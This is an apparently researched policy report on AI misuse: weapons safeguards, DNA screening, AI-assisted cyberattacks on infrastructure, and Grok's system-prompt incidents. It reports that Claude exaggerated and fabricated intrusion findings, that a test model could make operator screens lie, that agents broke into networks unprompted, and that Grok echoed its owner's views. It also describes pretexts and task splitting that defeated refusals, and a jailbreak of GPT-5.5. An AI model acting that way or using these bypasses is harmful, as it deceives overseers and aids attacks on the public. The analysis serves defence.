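AI companies have to choose safeguards before anyone can run a better trial. Several have set thresholds for how much a model can help with chemical and biological weapons, and have promised stronger safeguards for one that could give a novice serious help. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for GPT-5 that August. Each acted as a precaution, without having shown that its model had crossed the threshold.

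Both models were in the laboratory trial, GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The weak result does not show that the precautions were unnecessary. The trial's uncertainty interval includes a twofold improvement per task, and a company that waits for proof of serious help might not get it until there is an attack. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also say that experts have not agreed how much help to a novice counts as meaningful, so two companies could see the same trial and disagree about whether a model had reached that threshold.

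### Refusals, classifiers and identity checks

Commercial models are trained to refuse requests for help with weapons, but this training seems to stop less than one might hope. In the computer study that Scale Labs describes, about nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the safeguards. This is partly because most biology has both kinds of use, and a model that refused to discuss it would be useless to students and doctors.

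Refusing matters more when the model can act as well as answer. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of test tasks, measures whether AI agents will carry out harmful requests that take several steps with software tools. It scores ability as well as willingness, because a model can agree to a harmful task and then fail at it, and a weak model that fails at everything could otherwise look safe. The designers kept 30 per cent of the tasks private so that developers could not train on them. Companies have since replaced the models tested in 2024, so their refusal rates are mostly of historical interest.

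In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude that it had detected since December 2025. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, a group in Yemen had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of guidance engineers to develop software for a guided rocket and a long-range ballistic missile. A freelance operator in Russia had used Claude Code to build a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and explode without human approval.

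In these cases the model did the harmful work, so its training to refuse had failed at least in part. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, and they do not show how often Claude refuses such requests. The Yemeni group test-fired its rocket, but Anthropic said the test appeared to have failed. Like the cult in Japan, the group had trouble turning a design into a working weapon.

The next barrier is the classifier, a separate model that reads a user's request and the main model's answer and blocks either if it looks dangerous. A user who persuades the main model to answer still has to get that answer past the classifier. The company can also update a classifier within days, without retraining the main model. But making a classifier stricter blocks more honest researchers as well as more dangerous requests, much as Claude's refusals frustrated staff at the CDC. The laboratory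 trial did not measure how well classifiers work, because the researchers had them switched off. Its participants therefore received more help than a member of the public would get from the same models with classifiers on.

The law lets AI companies choose most of their own safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but neither it nor any American federal statute requires refusal training or classifiers.

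A company can avoid some of the conflict between safety and usefulness by checking who its users are. It can give verified biologists fuller answers and everyone else a more restricted model, as some companies also do with models that are good at hacking. This works well against an anonymous teenager, but less well against a qualified scientist who has bad intentions or whose government does.

Anthropic faced this problem in its biology cases. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. The Tribune's account is less definite. The users were working scientists, some possibly supported by a state, and Anthropic could not always tell whether their work was legitimate. Some had evaded the company's ban on use from their countries and tried to hide the purpose of their research. Anthropic closed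 the accounts and, in biological cases, used firm refusals, weaker models and closer monitoring. Those steps were reasonable if the company was unsure, but they required it to judge scientists' intentions from their chats. Even if Anthropic had checked who the scientists were and where they worked, it would have been just as unsure about what they wanted.

### Chemical suppliers and DNA orders

An attacker who gets a plan from a model still needs materials, which usually have to come from a supplier. For chemical weapons, the main safeguard is control of precursors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined, bans making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, including a new one. However, its declarations and inspections depend mainly on lists of known agents and precursors, and governments find it harder to watch for a substance they don't know about.

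The researchers behind the drug-design experiment thought the gap was serious. Many companies make molecules to order, and the researchers called this business "poorly regulated, with few if any checks" on new and extremely toxic agents. They wrote this in 2022 as chemists describing their own trade, and had not investigated it by testing suppliers. They recommended a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine, which would help only if somebody at the supplier or in the laboratory recognised the danger.

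Biology has a more developed system for screening orders. Laboratories usually order long stretches of DNA from specialist companies rather than make them. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and how within a few years suppliers could use software to check orders. The software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

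This screening has been voluntary for most of its history. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls it "largely an honor system" and complains that a supplier who skips the checks may win the order. He wants Congress to make the checks compulsory (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

In the best-known test of the screening software, reported in *Science* in October 2025, researchers found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past it. The test was run only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies had written and distributed corrections before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times. The episode is fairly encouraging, because the researchers found the gap first and warned the people who could close it. But it also means that a supplier who never updates its screening software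 will become less safe as design tools improve.

American rules have recently become much stricter for researchers with federal money. In 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research, as ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main changes. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to defeat their checks, whereas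 the old system let suppliers vouch for themselves.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees what the customer makes. Under the new rules, a machine may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

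These penalties are strong, but they apply only to people who take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Terrorist groups are unlikely to have federal research grants, so the policy mostly protects against misuse inside universities and institutes, unless suppliers screen every customer. Many probably will because it is simpler, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, NIST's part depends on funding, and a later president can revise it.

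Congress could close the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The House has its own bill, and California's legislature has considered a state law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also have commercial reasons for their position, though these don't make it wrong. Manufacturers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost, and AI companies benefit if someone else stops the attacks that their own safeguards miss. In mid-November both congressional bills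 were still pending, and NTI was already asking for a combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

A national law would still leave the problem of foreign suppliers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them. This would work for large exporters but do little about small suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

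### What disappears with an open-weight model

Most of the safeguards on the model itself, including classifiers, identity checks, monitoring and account bans, work only when the developer runs the model on its own servers. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own or rented machines, none of these applies, and the developer would never learn of the misuse. Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the download, and fine-tuning can remove it.

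A specialised design program may have even fewer safeguards. The one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was not a chatbot and had not been trained to refuse anything. Its users set the objective themselves, as they must to design drugs. The researchers therefore recommended that developers let outsiders use such models through an online interface and release the code and data only on request. That would give a developer some control over who uses the program and how, but it would make the program harder for scientists to inspect or improve.

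A developer who wants to release a model openly can leave the most hazardous material out of its training data. This limits what the model can do as well as what it will do, so the protection should survive fine-tuning better than a trained refusal. Someone could still train the model on the missing material, but they would have to find it and understand it well enough to choose the right parts, and a novice would struggle with both.

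Checks by suppliers do not depend on the model. A DNA company can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer got the sequence from a commercial chatbot, an open-weight model or a published paper. Open release therefore makes these checks more important and strengthens the case for applying them to private buyers too. Open release matters more for chemistry than for biology, because a chemical supplier has no equivalent of the DNA databases and may have only a list of known substances to check orders against.

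## AI directed against infrastructure: from Industroyer to GTG-1002

An attacker can black out a city using equipment that is already in place and can be controlled over a network, so they don't have to order materials from a supplier, as the maker of a chemical or biological weapon does. They do have to reach that network and know which instructions to send. Russian hackers managed both in Ukraine in December 2016, with software that contained no AI.

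Security companies named the software Industroyer or CrashOverride. Around midnight on 17 December it opened circuit breakers at a transmission substation that supplied part of Kyiv. LMU's *Industroyer* (2026), a set of lecture notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption, and attributes the attack to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. ESET, which discovered the malware, thought it highly probable that Industroyer had caused the outage, according to a review by E-ISAC and SANS. The industrial security company Dragos confirmed in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that it had.

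Industroyer could control a substation's switches and breakers directly, according to the ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov in eSecurity Planet's *Malware Behind Ukraine Blackout Analyzed*. It used communication protocols that power, water and gas systems use worldwide. Much of this equipment does not check who sent an instruction, so a message from malware works as well as one from the control room. Like Perimeter, the software needed very little intelligence to be dangerous, because its developers had decided in advance what it would do and had got it onto the right network. As of mid-2017, outside researchers did not know how they had gained access to the network (C4ISRNET, 2017).

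The power came back after just over an hour, whereas a cyberattack on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 had caused outages of up to six hours. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" for malware with such capabilities. One reason is that staff could restore the supply by hand. Dragos pointed out that grid operators train regularly for losses of similar size because storms cause them too.

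Another reason is that the attack partly failed. Joe Slowik, a Dragos researcher, later concluded that the attackers had hoped to do much more damage, according to SecurityWeek. In his reconstruction, they also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when they sense an electrical fault. This part of the software did not work. If it had, the staff who quickly restored power by hand would have been switching on unprotected equipment and might have wrecked it.

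### GTG-1002: what the people did and what the model did

Most of the work in an attack like this comes before the final instruction. Someone has to find a way into the network, map it and steal the passwords that lead further in. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of spies had used Claude to do most of this work.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic named the group behind it GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group wanted information, and Anthropic describes no attempt to interfere with a physical plant.

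The group built a framework around Claude Code that split each operation into small tasks and passed them to many copies of the model. The copies used ordinary, freely available security tools, and people made the decisions between stages.

| Stage | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Chose the targets and gave Claude a false account of the work | Very little |
| Mapping | Very little | Examined the systems of several targets at once |
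| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) | Found weaknesses and prepared a way to use them (1 to 4 hours) |
| Moving further in | Approved the use of stolen logins and access to especially sensitive systems | Collected logins and worked out which systems they opened |
| Taking data | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2 to 6 hours) |

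Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In the two stages for which times were reported, people contributed only about 3 to 5 per cent of the hours. These shares measure only labour. Claude had autonomy in how it carried out the work, but people kept all the control that mattered, because they chose the victims and could have stopped an operation at any approval step.

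Claude's refusal training failed because the group's members falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing a client's defences. Each small task looked like something such a firm would ask for, and no single copy of the model received the whole plan.

The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The group had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In spying, such errors mostly waste time, but in an attack on a control room they could set off an alarm early or stop a machine that the attacker never meant to touch.

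Anthropic eventually detected the operation because its activity was so persistent. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned victims and authorities. By then some intrusions had succeeded, and there were signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Banning an attacker's accounts stops them from using the model, but it does not remove the access they have already gained to victims' systems.

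Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, mainly because Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same group or check the story. Others thought "autonomous" overstated the automation of familiar tools. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders and recommends in the same document that they use AI. Warnings from American agencies a year later make it much easier to believe the general claim that attackers run intrusions through language models, but they don't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, which only Anthropic can check.

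Even with the false claims, a model can help an attacker by letting them try more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of experts can attack three utilities in a month, with a 0.3 chance of getting into each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If the team uses a model that has only a 0.15 chance with each utility but can attack 30 of them, the chance rises to 1 − 0.85³⁰, or about 99 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they are not if the utilities share a supplier or a warning service, because one early detection could then protect many of them and one flaw could expose them all.

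### What the test ranges measure

Controlled tests give firmer figures than the GTG-1002 operation, which nobody outside Anthropic can repeat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

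A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed it soon afterwards. Both models got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial part, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Their failures were therefore not evidence that they lacked the skills to attack industrial systems. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

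Both ranges are small, undefended and unmonitored. The model starts inside the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Three successes in ten attempts is a good result for an attacker on a range, who can start again after each failure. At a real plant, the first failed attempt might alert the staff and cause later attempts to fail too.

AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Zero Energy simulates a research company with three separate network areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. Its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.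 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 over 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 over 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. To solve the range, the models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

AISI says these results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This seems right about the models' skill, since a bigger budget or a human partner would probably improve their performance. But success was easier in the test than it would be for an ordinary user attacking a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main security features, and no security team was there to respond. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without having to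 break in, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thinks the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, because many of those networks have weaker security than one would hope.

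### Tests on industrial equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor that sells security services, tested two unnamed leading models on real industrial equipment, which Zero Energy lacked. The isolated laboratory in Virginia resembled a factory, with hundreds of devices, controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The models received the network's boundaries and general directions, but no technical documents. They achieved all eight of the company's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the zone that controls machines. In the last test, a model gained administrator rights after finding the robotic arm, then moved the arm.

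The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as Industroyer did and as a skilled engineer could have done. But a single run combined work that would have taken several experts days.

According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the rules required the models to stop for human approval before they exploited a weakness or caused a physical effect. A person therefore took part in every harmful step, much as in GTG-1002. Causing lasting damage is also much harder than moving an arm. To wreck a turbine or poison a water supply, an attacker has to understand the physical process and defeat the people and devices that keep it within safe limits.

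Planning is another weak point. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about water and power systems and asked them for attack plans. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and a plan that starts from access the attacker lacks is of little use. Frenos also says its study does not show that AI can pick targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

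### The attacks of 2026

In January 2026 an intruder used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface for a water utility as a possible route to the utility's control systems. Dragos, which reported the case in May, found no evidence that the intruder reached those systems. The AI made finding a target and planning faster, but it invented no new methods.

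Attackers have also caused physical damage. In the six months to October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. Its involvement can't be ruled out, because victims often can't tell what wrote the attacker's instructions, but it would be wrong to count these as AI attacks, and people could do this kind of damage before they had AI to help them.

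American agencies now see AI in many less destructive intrusions. On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about programs that connect a language model to hacking tools. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The programs exploit the same weaknesses that attackers already used, but faster and against more organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the federal agencies affected.

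One of these programs, ARTEX, is free and takes little expertise to use. The FBI found that attackers had used it against targets in many industries, including energy, since at least August. Some gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* adds that the program's conspicuous activity on a network may set off alarms, though its speed leaves defenders little time to react. Its author removed it in October because of the abuse, but by then other people had copies.

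In all of these cases, people set the goal. AI systems can also break into networks that nobody told them to attack, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. When people direct the attack, AI lets them work faster and on a larger scale, and it lets less skilled people take part. It does not yet give them dependable knowledge of a particular plant, and there is no public evidence that an AI system has caused a power cut.

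### AI that the operator connects

The attackers in these cases all had to gain access without permission. Utilities also give AI access when they connect it to operational technology, the systems that run pumps, turbines and breakers. They have reasonable grounds for doing so, such as predicting faults and saving fuel. But an attacker who can redirect the AI can use the connection the utility built instead of finding another way to reach the machines. The attacker might feed the AI false readings, hide instructions in a document it reads or bribe someone to change its system prompt.

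On 3 December 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published joint advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, judge whether a particular use is worth them, set rules for testing it, and build in oversight and safety. The risks it names include a model of the plant becoming less accurate over time and AI bypassing a safety process. Both can happen by accident, but an attacker could also cause the second on purpose.

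Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and International Partners Issue Guidance for Secure AI in Infrastructure* lists more specific advice for operators, including testing AI in a controlled setting first, keeping a person involved in decisions, watching the system's output for anything odd and having a way to fail safely. Operators should also make suppliers disclose any AI in their products, since manufacturers increasingly build it into devices. Otherwise a utility could unknowingly give AI access to its systems by replacing an old controller.

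This advice is sensible but not binding, and keeping a person involved is harder than it sounds. In one of Booz Allen's tests, a model found that it could send commands to the controllers and also "make the operator screens lie". A supervisor who relied on those screens would approve the wrong action or see no reason to object. A president whose only information comes from one warning model has the same problem. People overseeing AI in a plant therefore need some gauges that the AI cannot alter.

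The US Department of Energy's Mjölnir testbed lets utilities test AI models before connecting them. Utilities can upload a model, attack it and measure how easily it is manipulated or leaks information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The tests evaluate the model, but the utility still has to decide what to connect it to. The simplest precaution is to let the AI read measurements but give it no means of sending commands. The AI then could not open a breaker by itself, though its bad advice could still mislead the staff.

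### Barriers inside the plant

Network separation keeps the machines that control a process apart from office computers and the internet. In Booz Allen's tests, it slowed the models and sometimes stopped them, but they often found another route. The usual weakness is a connection that somebody needs for their work. One gateway in the laboratory had open, authenticated links to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so whoever controlled the gateway could reach all of them. Settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Zero Energy's builders left the gap in the router even though national experts had helped them.

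Manual operation limits the harm after an attacker gets through. It shortened both Ukrainian outages, and LMU's *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026) warns that fully automated systems without it may stay down longer. A utility can fall back on manual operation only if it keeps the hand controls and enough people who know how to use them, which is expensive for something it rarely needs. According to Slowik's account of Industroyer, staff must also be able to check the equipment before they switch it back on.

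A simple local control can block an attack even after network defenses fail. In one Booz Allen test, a setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

Independent safety systems are the last automatic barrier. They shut a process down when pressure, heat or current becomes dangerous, regardless of what the main controls are doing. In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. If they had succeeded, they could have made the process dangerous without triggering an automatic shutdown. But they made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down, as designed, and the investigation uncovered the malware. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have prevented the change, but staff had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming.

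A safety system is therefore much less independent if attackers can reach it over the same network as everything else. AI could make such systems easier to find. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model detected a protective relay repeatedly trying to connect to a device that never responded. The model identified the relay as important for safety and found a way to impersonate the missing device, which could have given it control of the relay under the right conditions. A mechanical relay or valve with no network connection would not be vulnerable to this attack.

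### Account monitoring and restricted models

A model's developer can monitor its own service for attacks, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but this can only detect attackers who use that service. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that most ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they showed no obvious restrictions when the user described the work as security testing.

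Developers have also limited who gets their most capable models. Anthropic initially released Mythos Preview only to a group of defensive partners, through Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026), to give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses first. It expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match the model. About three weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, GPT-5.5 came close to it on The Last Ones and did better on some other tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's testers also developed a jailbreak in six hours that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

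OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version has safeguards that block harmful cyber work, and it refuses more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high risk. Vetted users can get fuller cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that this less restricted version discovered two previously unknown flaws during a test. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra is also more restricted than the one AISI tested, and that users need separate vetting for its cyber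 functions.

Restricting the capability rather than the whole model lets most people benefit from Astra, but the safeguards then have to withstand every user. OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, which is plausible and would be an improvement. A determined state could still try to pass the vetting, steal the model or train its own.

At best, restricting a model's release delays wider access to its capabilities. AISI estimates that open-weight models now trail the best commercial ones in cyber capability by four to six months, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. On that estimate, a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra could become available for anyone to download between January and March 2027. Haigh says only that this will probably happen during 2027. Frenos's results suggest that attacks on industrial systems using open-weight models are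 further off, since the best such model in its study produced a workable plan in only 36.2 per cent of attempts.

Having a few months to fix flaws helps a water utility much less than a software company. The software company can fix a flaw and send the correction to its customers overnight, but the utility may run the same controllers for decades and have to stop the pumps to update them. Haigh recommends fixing flaws within hours, which few plants could do. His advice for equipment that nobody can scan, patch or monitor is more realistic for them. He recommends taking it off the internet or replacing it, and assuming until then that an attacker may already be inside.

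## Grok in 2025: a chatbot with a mass audience given new instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI owned both the chatbot Grok and X, the social network where Grok posts. It therefore already had access to a mass audience, whereas an outsider attacking a power grid must first break into its network. Any X user can tag Grok under a post and get a public reply. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and in July it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Both times xAI blamed a change to the model's instructions rather than the model itself.

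For each reply, xAI's software combines the system prompt, the thread on X and the user's question into one text, which the model continues. Every request includes the same system prompt, so whoever edits it immediately changes all later replies without retraining the model. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact (2025) that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

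### May: an instruction about South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the Grok bot's prompt on X. xAI said in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service with comments about attacks on white farmers. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had evidently hard-coded the answer, since chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She thought a mistake had made it appear far more often than intended.

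The episode lasted "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). X deleted the replies, and by the next day they had apparently stopped. xAI said an employee had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, but did not name the employee or publish the text of the instruction. Grok also generated replies to users saying it had been instructed to treat the genocide claim as real, but these are weak evidence because a model can generate a false account of its own prompt. When Fortune (2025) asked who had the authority to give such an order, xAI did not immediately reply.

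Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, and he posted several more the day after the incident, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. These claims made many people suspect him, but they don't show who edited the prompt or whether anyone senior approved the edit. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok was instructed to suppress criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made that change without asking anyone for confirmation. If both explanations are true, someone was twice able to redirect a product with a mass audience without a colleague's agreement.

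On 15 May Grok also questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests this may have been a side effect of the new instructions. If they told Grok to doubt mainstream accounts, it could have applied them to a subject their author didn't have in mind.

### July: instructions about tone

On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". NPR reported that over that weekend xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) dates the prompt change to Monday, 7 July, and reports that Grok's answers had moved to the right. In one answer, Grok argued that electing more Democrats would be harmful, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

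On 8 July the replies became much worse. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted Nazi references, sometimes without prompting from users. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), signed by members of Congress, says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and paused Grok's replies in the evening.

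xAI's later explanation concerned other instructions and, this time, blamed no employee. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had restored some obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had identified three harmful ones through experiments that included ablations, or removing parts to see whether the behaviour changes. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these made Grok go along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

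Outsiders could not check this because they did not have the upstream code or the full text the model received. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that one researcher doubted that the line xAI had deleted from the public prompt was the cause. That doubt fits xAI's account but does not confirm it.

### Was either incident deliberate?

Someone clearly directed Grok in May, since xAI itself said that the change instructed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. Only the constant repetition looks like an error. Whether a rogue employee or someone acting for the company made the change affects who is to blame, but users would have seen the same replies either way.

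The July posts are harder to classify. There is no evidence that anyone at xAI asked for praise of Hitler, and a company trying to sell a chatbot had good reason not to want it. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", so some of the direction came from users trying to provoke it. But xAI chose to make Grok less careful about giving offence, and Musk had complained that it was "parroting legacy media". xAI probably intended to move Grok to the right, and the Nazi posts were a reckless mistake made in doing so. Semafor compares this with Google's Gemini, which depicted Nazi soldiers as Black because Google wanted its pictures of people to be more diverse.

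A model can also favour its owner's views without a written instruction to do so. In mid-July xAI admitted that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said, to align itself with the company. The system prompt at the time contained no command to agree with Musk, so an auditor searching for one would not have found it. xAI then added a line telling the model to rely on its own independent analysis, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who follows published prompts closely.

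### Why access was no obstacle

Outsiders who want to spread propaganda on X have to build an audience, often with fake accounts that the platform may delete. Grok had an official account, and users came to it with questions, sometimes to settle what was true. Because xAI owned X, it did not need another company's permission to publish Grok's posts there, and the people who would normally remove hateful posts worked for the same owner. The only safeguards against a slant that the owner wanted were therefore its own staff, the law, and the willingness of users and advertisers to leave.

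People noticed the May change because Grok brought up South Africa when users hadn't asked about it. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, Grok would have given far fewer strange replies, and most readers would have had no reason to suspect a change.

### Experiments with secretly slanted assistants

Several research teams have tested what a less obvious slant does. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, discussed their plan with the assistant and then revised it. On average, Democrats with the conservative assistant cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans with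 the liberal assistant raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

In another task, people used the assistant to read up on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage. The slanted versions generally shifted their opinions too, although the liberal one shifted them no more than the neutral one on topics that liberals tend to support. Just over half the people with a slanted assistant recognised the slant, but they were not measurably less influenced by it. Those who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their opinions less in a few of the comparisons. Neither result is firm, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice a slant or to know about AI. They also measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

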